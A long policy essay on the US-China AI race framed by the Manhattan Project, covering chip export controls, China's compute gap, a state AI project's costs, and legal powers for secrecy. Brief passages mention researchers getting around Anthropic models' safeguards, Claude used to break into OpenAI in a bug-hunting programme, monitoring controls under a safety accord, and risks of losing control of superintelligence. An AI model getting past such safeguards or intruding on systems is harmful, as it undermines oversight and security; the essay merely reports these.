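Chinese companies could also use Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting time in foreign data centres. The rule of 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that provides companies based in China with computing power above a set threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes that the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.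 The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on.

The same rule that tightened the government's limits on chips also removed the AI Diffusion Rule's export control on some model weights.

### How far behind China is in compute

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye measured the rooftop cooling equipment in satellite images, calculated how much power the buildings could use, and combined this with Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI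 data centre in the world.

The margin of error runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the top figure is only about 12% of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye found just two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Aschenbrenner had feared that China would build power stations and data centres faster than the United States. China has abundant energy but lacks the chips to fill the data centres.

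Production figures show a similar gap. In its report on Huawei's plans, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so Huawei's output would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% as much computing power. These figures don't measure how much compute each country has, because they leave out other Chinese chipmakers and Nvidia's customers are spread around the world. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that even the US government lacks much of the information needed to work out China's total.

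Huawei's AI chips are worse value than Nvidia's and in short supply. If Huawei's latest chip costs $20,000, Epoch's figures imply that it provides about 30% as much calculation per dollar as Nvidia's. That roughly threefold gap is close to what Aschenbrenner guessed in 2024. Even a company willing to pay the extra may not get enough chips. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home.

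The best evidence on delay concerns Moonshot. People who spoke to The Business Times said the company expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Its Kimi K3 model was about 4.4 months behind the American frontier when it came out. The lag grows until the next release, so for models like K3 it would average about 7.4 months with a six-month interval and 10.4 months with a one-year interval. The longer interval would therefore add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, or more if the new models were also weaker.

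This is only a forecast from unnamed sources. Moonshot might keep some access through licences or evasion, and smaller updates such as Kimi K3.1 Pro would shorten the lag between major releases. But by late November, data centre operators in Asia were already looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, which suggests they took the rule seriously.

### Leaks and substitutes

The largest known leak was of chip parts. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, made about three million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, for a company secretly buying them for Huawei. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that these gave China as much computing power as a million H100s, more than Epoch expects from Huawei's whole output in 2026. Even the highest estimates of smuggled finished chips were typically only in the tens of thousands.

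China also benefited from the United States' delay in restricting high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the last few months of 2024, before the limits took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks. Epoch expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026 and to make 1.5 million chips that year, about a third of them with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. The smuggling estimate is highly speculative because it relies on unexplained revenue increases at two distributors.

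These leaks may be hard to repeat. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output could remain around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied, which Epoch considers implausible, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Chinese chips are becoming a better substitute for Nvidia's, but switching to them has been difficult. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Ascend's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so developers struggle to reach the chips' rated performance. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model.

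Other companies have since gone further. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. The controls give Chinese laboratories a strong reason to use Ascend chips and report the problems they find, which helps Huawei improve its software. Epoch finds that the laboratories increasingly use domestic chips but still choose Nvidia's when they can get them.

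### Would a rival find its own?

Groves's uranium monopoly covered nearly all the output of existing mines but much less of the ore still in the ground. Advanced chipmaking is more concentrated. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, three companies supply the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The United States needs its allies' help to control this supply, as Groves needed Belgium's help to control the ore from the Congo.

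Uranium was easier to replace than chips because the Soviet Union could find it by sending enough people to search for it. Groves told the Secretary of War in 1945 that undiscovered deposits probably existed in places such as China and Manchuria, but he doubted that those countries could use them to challenge the monopoly. Within about two years of starting their crash programme, the Soviets were getting hundreds of tons of uranium a year, mostly from Eastern Europe.

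Unlike uranium, lithography machines cannot be mined, and Epoch does not expect China to produce its own advanced ones until after 2030. Until then, SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Huawei is trying to compensate by putting more silicon in each chip and connecting thousands of chips together. It also plans to stack layers of circuits, but its first AI chip made this way should arrive in 2030, two years after Nvidia's. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least then.

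Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That is at least half of what Nvidia will make in 2026, so China would still be at least four years behind in quantity, about as long as the atomic monopoly lasted. This comparison understates China's disadvantage because Nvidia's output is growing too. Epoch estimates that it will approach the equivalent of 100 million H100s a year by 2028.

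The CIA underestimated the Soviet Union's uranium supply because it put too much faith in pre-war surveys. Today's forecasts of a Chinese chip shortage rely heavily on the belief that China cannot soon make advanced lithography machines. One contributor to *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a forum discussion, thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030, if it masters these machines and American developers run short of power. But even if China built a machine in a laboratory in 2028, it would still have to make it reliable enough for factory use, and Huawei would need many of them.

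Supply also matters for longer in AI. Once the Soviets had enough plutonium for a bomb, the United States could not prevent a test by acquiring more uranium. An AI developer with enough chips to match today's best model needs more to match next year's, as well as more to serve customers and run experiments. A permanent shortage can hold a rival back even after it has mastered the basic technology.

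### Scarce chips and stolen ideas

Better algorithms can make up for some of that shortage. Uranium offered savings of this kind too, since a heavy-water reactor needed far less of it than a graphite one, but they were limited. In AI the savings have continued for years. The estimate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, in which the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, lets us work out how they interact with secrecy. If a rival's supply of chips does not grow, the number of months it needs to match an existing model is

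T = h × log₂(C / c)

where h is the number of months it takes for the compute requirement to halve, C is the compute that the leader used and c is the compute that the rival has. A rival with one-sixteenth of the compute needs four halvings, or 32 months.

The table shows how many months secrecy would add if it forced the rival to make the improvements itself, at half the speed. The last row assumes the rival's compute grows fivefold a year, the same rate as frontier training compute.

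| Rival's compute, compared with the leader's | Months if insights leak | Months if they stay secret | Months gained by secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half, not growing | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| A quarter, not growing | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| A sixteenth, not growing | 32 | 64 | 32 |
| A sixteenth, growing fivefold a year | 13 | 16 | 3 |

Secrecy and chip controls therefore strengthen each other. Hiding better algorithms can add years to the lead if the rival cannot get more chips and has to rely on algorithms to progress, but only a few months if it can buy chips quickly. The assumption that secrecy halves the rival's progress is invented and probably overstates the effect of secrecy, since Chinese companies publish many methods and discover others independently.

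The actual Chinese lag of about seven months is shorter than any of the delays in the table. Horinger has about one-fourteenth of Colossus 2's capacity, but comparing the two sites probably exaggerates the gap in compute available for training. Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips abroad, and American companies use much of their compute to serve customers. Distillation also helps Chinese companies, because the American company's chips produce the answers that the Chinese company trains on. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) points out that distillation could undercut the chip controls.

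A shortage of chips also limits what a thief can do with a stolen idea. A technique that doubles the efficiency of training is equivalent to adding 81,000 H100s at Horinger, but more than a million at Colossus 2. Some secrets, such as how to keep an enormous training run stable, are of little use to a company without enough chips for one. A developer with fewer chips gains less computing power from the theft, but it may need the gain more because it has fewer other ways to catch up.

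A rival short of chips may also learn to manage without the leader's secrets. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the chip controls to China's move towards open-weight models that use compute efficiently. American developers can apply the same efficient methods to more chips, but these methods also reduce the compute needed for a given capability. A limit that would have kept a capability out of China in 2024 may therefore be too loose to do so in 2026, even without smuggled chips or stolen ideas.

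## Could a government project replace private AI development at its present scale?

In 2026 four American technology companies will spend about six times as much on buildings and equipment, mostly for AI, as the Manhattan Project cost at its peak, measured as a share of the economy. No such industry existed for the atomic bomb. A government that wanted to run AI development itself would have to take over this industry, direct it or outspend it.

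### The commission's proposal

The best-known official call for a government project came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The first recommendation in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2024 Recommendations* (2024) is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission wanted multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a "DX rating", the highest priority for defence orders, so that suppliers would serve the project first. The recommendation does not specify an amount of funding or mention secrecy.

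It is also unclear about the goal, because the same sentence defines AGI both as systems "as good as or better than" people at all cognitive work and as systems that surpass the best human minds at every task. The second is a much harder project.

The commission's chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) found the United States ahead of China in AI models and total compute, and the United States and its partners ahead in advanced chips. It called the two countries "neck-and-neck" across a wider group of technologies that included batteries, biotechnology and quantum computing. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but the commission's annual report gave no evidence for this and mentioned AGI only where it recommended the project.

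Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, had proposed the idea. He told Axios (2025) that Americans should assume China could surprise them at any time and should not wait for intelligence agencies to warn them. That worry is reasonable, since the CIA expected the first Soviet bomb later than it came, but it would justify almost any programme.

Kuiken thought the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and pointed out that the Manhattan Project had used contractors too. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the Hanford reactors for a fee of one dollar, but the government paid for Hanford and owned it, and DuPont had no other customers for plutonium.

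*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the security argument that the commission left out. It describes the leading American laboratories as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" and discusses who should own a national project, how to fund it and how to protect it from spies.

### What Washington did instead

Aschenbrenner expected Washington to be asking for an AGI Manhattan Project by about 2026 or 2027. Congress passed a much smaller measure in December 2025. Its *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence act, required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI. The committee must meet at least four times a year, forecast AI's course, and study what rivals are doing. Its report is due on 31 January 2027, and its mandate ends that December. According to Lawfare, the same act directs the NSA to write guidance on protecting advanced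 AI from theft or sabotage by states. The commission's own priorities may also have shifted, since its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) begins with a proposal for a new agency to enforce sanctions and export controls.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025, sounds closer to a Manhattan Project. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), compares the two in "urgency and ambition". It directs the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers, the government's scientific data and robotic laboratories into one platform for research with AI. The Department of Energy (2025) says the aim is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

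The mission applies AI to fields such as fusion and biotechnology. It trains models for science but leaves the development of general frontier models to the companies, which it treats as partners. The order provides no money, and its main deadlines are subject to appropriations from Congress. It requires vetting of users and compliance with classification rules, but it also encourages international collaboration and lists publications among the achievements that the Energy Secretary must report each year.

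The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI) involves the leading developers directly. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document with four layers of checks:

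- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that tests whether those controls work
- an outside auditor who tests them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the results

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in December. By 31 December they are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board review by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

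The four layers are meant to keep models from causing harm, not to keep foreign spies out, even though the Director of National Intelligence chairs the government's side of these talks. Outside auditors would also let more people see how a laboratory works. The approval of GPT-5.6's customers and the NSA's oversight of unreleased models come nearer to government control, but they too leave the research and the spending to the companies.

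### Six times the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion over the war. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, puts the project's peak spending at 0.4% of GDP and NASA's peak during the Apollo moon programme at 0.8%. The figures for 2026 come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

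| Effort | Period | Spending | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project's peak, scaled to the economy of 2025 | One year | $122 billion | 0.4% |
| Apollo's peak, scaled to the economy of 2025 | One year | $244 billion | 0.8% |
| Four companies, forecast | 2026 | $720–740 billion | About 2.4% |
| Four companies, actual | July–September 2026 | Over $210 billion | About 2.8%, at an annual rate |

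The last two percentages are based on a GDP of about $30.5 trillion, inferred from Berg and Ho's figures. The economy has grown since mid-2025, so the true shares are slightly lower.

Company totals are a rough measure of AI spending. They include Amazon's warehouses and data centres outside the United States, but leave out SpaceX and many other companies that build data centres. Even if only half the money went to AI, that half would be three times the Manhattan Project's share. The 2026 total is also nearly three times the 2024 total, according to Chang (2026) in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*.

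About $730 billion a year is an enormous sum for a government. The defence act that created the steering committee authorised roughly $900 billion for all of national defence.

AI development, however, employs fewer people than the Manhattan Project did. The project employed about one American in 1,100 at its peak. The 20,900 AI researchers and engineers in Zeki's counts would be about one American in 16,000 even if they all lived in the United States. The true difference is smaller, because the wartime figure includes construction workers and Zeki's does not. Even so, a government could vet this many researchers much more easily than it could pay for their computers.

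### How large a training run could a state have bought?

In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run a national project could complete by the end of 2027. They assumed that the project would spend the same share of GDP as the Apollo program, or $244 billion a year, for three years. Hardware would take 80% of the budget, and each year's chips would perform 30% more calculations per dollar than the last. Running all those chips for 100 days at 40% of their rated speed would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations.

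They then made another estimate by pooling the AI hardware they expected American companies to buy anyway. That came to the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their headline figure, 2 × 10²⁹, is about 500 times the largest run known at the time, for xAI's Grok 3, and roughly 10,000 times GPT-4's. They thought a project could reach it about two years ahead of schedule.

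The leading laboratories seldom publish their training compute, but two rough calculations give similar figures for today's largest private runs. If training compute has kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 3 came out in February 2025, the largest runs now use about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, has the computing power of a little over a million H100s, about one twenty-third of Berg and Ho's pool. A similar 100-day run there would use about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Either figure is about 20 times Grok 3's compute and about 4% of the imagined national run's, although that run was not due for another year.

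The gap comes mainly from how the companies use their chips, not from a lack of money. Three years of the imagined project would cost $732 billion, almost exactly what the four companies expect to spend in 2026 alone. But the companies divide their chips among competing developers and many sites, and use a large share of them to serve customers. A state could have assembled a much larger training run mainly by putting the chips together.

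### Buying, directing or outbidding

In 1942 only a government would have paid for a uranium enrichment plant, because the plant had no product to sell. The leading AI companies get their money from customers and investors, and a government project would have to replace that funding or leave it in place.

Buying the companies would be the most complete solution and the most expensive. In November, investors paid Anthropic $81.3 billion for only part of the company, which is two-thirds of a year's budget for a project on the Manhattan scale. Buying Google, Meta and Microsoft would also mean buying search engines, social networks and office software that the project would not need.

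Calls for public ownership have grown louder, but mostly because of concerns about jobs, wealth and power rather than secrecy. In June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, days after Senator Bernie Sanders had made a similar case, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. The free-market think tank R Street argued against any such control in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In October the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called for taking them away from "oligarchs". A government with a minority stake would share in the profits, so it would gain if the companies sold their models as widely as possible, which is the opposite of what secrecy requires.

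Directing the companies through contracts, as Kuiken suggested, looks cheaper, but only while they keep selling to the public. At its recent rate, Anthropic takes in $67 billion a year. If the government told Anthropic to stop selling its models and replaced the lost income, that one company would use more than half of a Manhattan-sized budget before the project bought any new chips. The government could instead let companies sell older models and pay them to keep the newest ones secret. That would cost less, but rivals could still query and copy the models on sale.

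To outbid the four companies, the government would have to set up a new laboratory and compete for the same chips and engineers. If the laboratory were funded at Apollo's share of GDP, it would have a third of what the companies are spending, and its orders would raise the price of chips for everyone. It would start behind the companies and might never overtake them.

Investors complicate all three options, because a listed company has to tell them about its business. Anyone could read in Anthropic's filing how much it had spent on compute. Listed companies can still do secret work, as defence contractors do. Lockheed Martin's shareholders know its income but few details of its classified aircraft, and they accept this because the government pays for the aircraft and will probably order more. But shareholders in an AI company would have to accept secrecy about the product that brings in nearly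 all its income.

### What a state could add

A state can vet staff with its own intelligence files and provide guarded sites, which companies cannot buy. RAND thought companies might need that kind of help to withstand the most capable states. A government project could provide it without being as large as the industry. Aschenbrenner imagined moving only a few hundred core researchers to a secure site.

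A state could also speed up the supply of power. Berg and Ho calculated that their 27 million chips would need 7.4 gigawatts if they were all in one place, compared with New York City's average use of 5.7 gigawatts. Power plants of more than three gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build. But energy companies were already planning 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027, and the government could give the project priority for equipment, as it did for the Manhattan Project. Berg and Ho put the cost of the plants at only about $8 billion, so permission and timing would be bigger obstacles than money for a project of this size.

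Pooling the chips would probably add the most. Even without extra money, Berg and Ho estimate, it would multiply the compute of the largest project by four or five, which they equate to about a year of growth in training compute. It would gain less than a year of overall progress, however, because algorithms improve at the same time. If compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms are worth nearly another threefold, effective compute grows about 14-fold a year. A single fivefold jump is then worth

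log 5 / log 14 ≈ 0.6 years

or about seven months. That happens to equal the average American lead over China, so pooling alone might double it. This would be a one-time gain, and a project would probably not get all of it. Developers have to test a very large run with smaller ones first, and Berg and Ho note that GPT-4.5's training took longer and needed more people than OpenAI had expected. Every chip moved to the project would also stop earning money from customers. But the gain would not depend on secrecy at all, and a rival short of chips could not copy it by stealing the plans.

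### Would a project provoke China?

A project on this scale could hide its methods but not its existence. Epoch AI used satellite pictures to estimate the size of Huawei's data centre, and Chinese analysts could do the same for a site that used more power than New York.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to. People who want to race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. But if China's government understands this, a visible American project would give China a reason to attack or sabotage it before it succeeded. A race would also leave less time to make sure anyone could control the superintelligence. And a government that did control it would hold overwhelming power over its own citizens as well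 as its rivals.

They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer that both hold back but races because it doubts the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. The difference can be seen with invented numbers. Suppose a country values mutual restraint at 4, winning a race against a rival that holds back at 3, a race between both at 1, and holding back while the rival races at 0. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

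4q > 3q + (1 − q)

which means when q is above one half. Inspections that made each side fairly confident in the other could then prevent the race. If winning is worth 5 instead of 3, the right-hand side becomes 4q + 1, and no amount of confidence is enough. Aschenbrenner's doubts about a treaty assume a prize of that size. Katzke and Futerman think the winner might lose control of what it had built, which makes the prize much smaller. So the disagreement is largely about how safe superintelligence would be for the country that built it first.

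Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, make a related objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that rivals would try to stop any state that made a bid for permanent dominance. Rivals could respond with spying, then cyberattacks on the training run, and finally physical attacks on data centres. The three expect this threat to deter such bids, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters nuclear attack, and they call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They still want the United States to protect model weights and track advanced chips, so they object to an open attempt at a monopoly but leave room for a good deal of secrecy.

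Aschenbrenner, who advocates a project, replies that the companies' data centres would alert China anyway. But an official programme would also reveal intentions, and a government that says it wants to win is more alarming than a company that wants customers. The history of the bomb gives advocates some support, because Stalin knew about the Manhattan Project but did not start a crash programme until after Hiroshima. However, he was fighting for survival and distrusted his spies, and neither is true of China now.

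The threat of sabotage may also be weaker than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suppose. A missile attack on a data centre in Texas would risk a war with the United States, and cyberattacks might delay a training run by only weeks. China would have to judge when American AI was close enough to superintelligence to justify the risk, which is hard to tell from outside. If the threat did work, it would apply to a private laboratory on the verge of superintelligence as much as to a government one. The main difference is that a single large government site would be easier to find.

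Even a crisis that stopped short of an attack on American soil could hurt the project. Berg and Ho warn that the government might start such a project during a conflict over Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's chips. The same conflict could persuade Congress to pay for 27 million chips and prevent their delivery.

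## What legal power would secrecy need, and what would it cost the leader?

A government that could not afford to replace the AI companies might instead order them to keep their research secret. No American law clearly allows this when a company funds the research itself. The executive order on ordinary classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Other laws cover private research, but each leaves out most of what an AI company knows.

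### Restricted Data

The closest precedent is the McMahon Act of 1946, which cut Britain off from American atomic secrets. It continued the Manhattan Project's controls in peacetime, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*. The act created a category called Restricted Data, which since 1954 has covered all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing fissile material and on using that material to generate energy, except what the government has declassified.

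Restricted Data is "born secret", as Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?*. The law applies as soon as the information exists, whoever thought of it, whereas an official normally has to decide that a document is secret. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work. Anyone who passes on Restricted Data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States can go to prison, and the Attorney General can ask a court to stop someone about to do so.

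A method of training language models is not nuclear data, so the act does not cover it. The act might cover a model that can explain how to build a bomb. Zhang and Henderson think such an explanation could break the law even if the model pieced it together from public sources. They add that such a model might itself be born secret if its weights were open, because nobody could reliably filter its answers after release. The government could perhaps use the act to block a dangerous release, but not to hide how a company trains its models.

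### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the government used the act against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer. Morland had worked out the main principles of the hydrogen bomb from interviews and unclassified sources. On 9 March Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, temporarily banned publication, and he extended the ban later that month.

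A prior restraint is an order that stops someone from publishing, and American courts presume that it violates the First Amendment right to free speech. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, thought this case was different because the Pentagon Papers described events at least three years old, and because Congress had passed a specific law against disclosing atomic data. He doubted that the article would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb without a large industry, but thought it might give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He reasoned that a later court could correct the mistake if he wrongly silenced the magazine, but nobody could undo a nuclear war.

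The defendants said the information was already public, and it soon spread further. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* recounts that physicists at a government laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Energy Department classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then explained the secret in a letter to another senator. One newspaper published that letter, and several others threatened to. The government dropped the case, and Morland's article appeared that November.

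The order delayed the article by about eight months, a little longer than the average American lead in AI. It protected the information for less time, because it bound only the magazine and its writer and could not stop others from reaching the same conclusions.

### Patents, exports and production orders

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can forbid an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application. The Federation of American Scientists notes that this applies even to inventions the government neither owns nor controls. The number of orders is growing. The group's table *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 in effect at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, including 356 new ones, nearly three times as many as the year before. But most orders cover government-sponsored work (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). Of the 674 new orders from 2020 to 2024,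 only 76 fell on private inventors, none of them in 2024. An AI company can avoid the act by not applying for a patent, and it has little reason to apply, since a patent would publish its method.

Export rules go further and can restrict what colleagues in a laboratory share with each other. The Commerce Department treats showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export to that person's country. A company may therefore need a licence to show the material to a foreign employee who is not a permanent resident. If the department put training methods on its control list, this "deemed export" rule would cover many conversations between colleagues. However, the rules generally exempt published information, so they help a company keep a secret but do little to stop one that wants to publish.

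The government has already used export law on finished models. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards. The department did this by letter, which let it restrict one company without writing a general rule. Mills calls it the first direct use of American export controls on model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule had included such controls, but the government never enforced that rule.

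The Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War, gives the president power over private industry. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the government regularly uses the act to make suppliers fill its orders first. The government can also force companies to accept contracts and can decide who gets their goods and services, but that allocation power is untested and has barely been used since the Korean War. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act on Anthropic, which would not let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Within days he had apparently dropped the threat, before any court could decide how far the act reaches. The administration instead declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and banned the government from using its products, according to Lawfare.

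The Defense Production Act was due to expire in September 2026, but in October President Trump announced up to $150 million under it for oil refineries (US Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). Its allocation power might let a president choose a model's customers. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says that, on a generous reading, a president could make cloud companies turn away customers the government had not vetted. But Congress wrote the act to secure supplies for defence, and the paper concludes that it does not allow a president to classify research or forbid open-weight releases.

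Government pressure can work without clear legal power. Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behaviour. OpenAI could have refused when officials asked it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, but it depends on the government's goodwill in many other ways.

### Is a training method speech?

Courts faced a similar question in the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program called Snuffle, argued that the rule stopped him from teaching his work or publishing it online. A federal court agreed that his program was speech. In 1999 an appeals court also ruled that source code, which people write and read, was protected speech, but it did not extend that protection to object code, which only machines read. Two other appeals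 courts soon held that source code expresses ideas but the government can still regulate what the code does. One of them upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs. The Supreme Court has never settled the question.

Mark and Scher conclude from these cases that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not model weights, which nobody can read. They expect a court to protect a university researcher's work more strongly than a company's. The government would therefore have more legal power over weights than over algorithmic insights. But Aschenbrenner thought the insights were more urgent to protect, and they are also harder to guard physically.

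To stop a researcher from publishing, the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher doubt that warnings about future AI would meet this standard, because the government in the *Progressive* case could point to bombs that had already destroyed cities. The hacking skills of the 2026 models might give a court more concrete evidence that a model is dangerous, but it would be much harder to prove the same about one of the hundreds of techniques used to train it.

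Mark and Scher think Congress would have to pass a new law, because courts now expect it to explicitly authorise decisions of great economic importance. They suggest the Atomic Energy Act as a model. The 2026 measures did not go that far. Mills reports that an executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary system for testing frontier models and ruled out compulsory licensing before release. The American AI Security Act, introduced in Congress on 18 September, would add mandatory requirements.

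Even with a new law, an agency might be too slow. Mark and Scher estimate that getting approval just to collect information from laboratories can take 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268, or nearly nine months, which is longer than a typical lead. Congress could waive these steps, and some rules about military matters are already exempt from public comment.

A government could avoid much of this trouble by paying for the research. People with security clearances sign secrecy agreements, which courts enforce. If the laboratories became contractors, as Aschenbrenner expected, their staff could accept the same terms, and the companies already hide their best methods. But contracts would not bind universities, companies that refused, or researchers who had already left, and people who sign them can still leak. In 2023 a member of the Air National Guard with a clearance posted secret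 documents about the war in Ukraine in an online chat group.

### Slower work and fewer people

The evidence on how much compartmentalisation slows research is historical and does not give a percentage. Secrecy delayed people on the same side when the German Army's rules kept a colleague's findings from Bothe and when Groves kept British engineers away from Hanford.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the first two of their security levels for insights add little burden to ordinary work. At the top two, they expect restrictions on travel, communication and access to change how a laboratory operates. They also expect security to conflict with productivity more for insights than for weights, because a company can protect a file of weights without restricting every conversation. If AI systems did more of the research, fewer people would need to know each method, which might reduce the loss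 of productivity.

Losing foreign staff could hurt the leader more than the daily friction would. The laboratories do not publish how many of their researchers are foreign citizens, but they hire from all over the world, and Google's main AI laboratory, DeepMind, is based in London. American security clearances normally require citizenship, though the government could make exceptions, as it did during the war. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he started the world's first reactor. A strict citizenship rule would have excluded both Fermi and the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs, but not the spies Theodore Hall, David Greenglass, George Koval and Oscar Seborer, who were all born in the United States.

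Researchers the leader shuts out may also help its rivals. In 1950 the American government revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He returned to China in 1955 and led its missile programme.

### Less outside scrutiny

Outsiders find problems that companies miss. The researchers who used Claude to break into OpenAI were taking part in a public bug-hunting programme, which a secret laboratory could not run. Independent safety researchers would also lose access to the newest models, though the government could give a few of them security clearance. Britain's AI Security Institute might lose access too. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that it is unclear whether companies may still share models with foreign governments under the White House's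 testing framework. Two months after announcing the framework, the White House had not published it, so the public could not tell which models it covered.

Warren thought that citizens could debate nuclear policy without knowing how a hydrogen bomb works. This is less true of AI, because people may need to know how a company trained and tested a model to judge whether it is safe. Secrecy can also weaken the courts that are supposed to check it. When *The Progressive* asked Warren to lift his ban, his written answer was classified, and the defendants were not allowed to read it.

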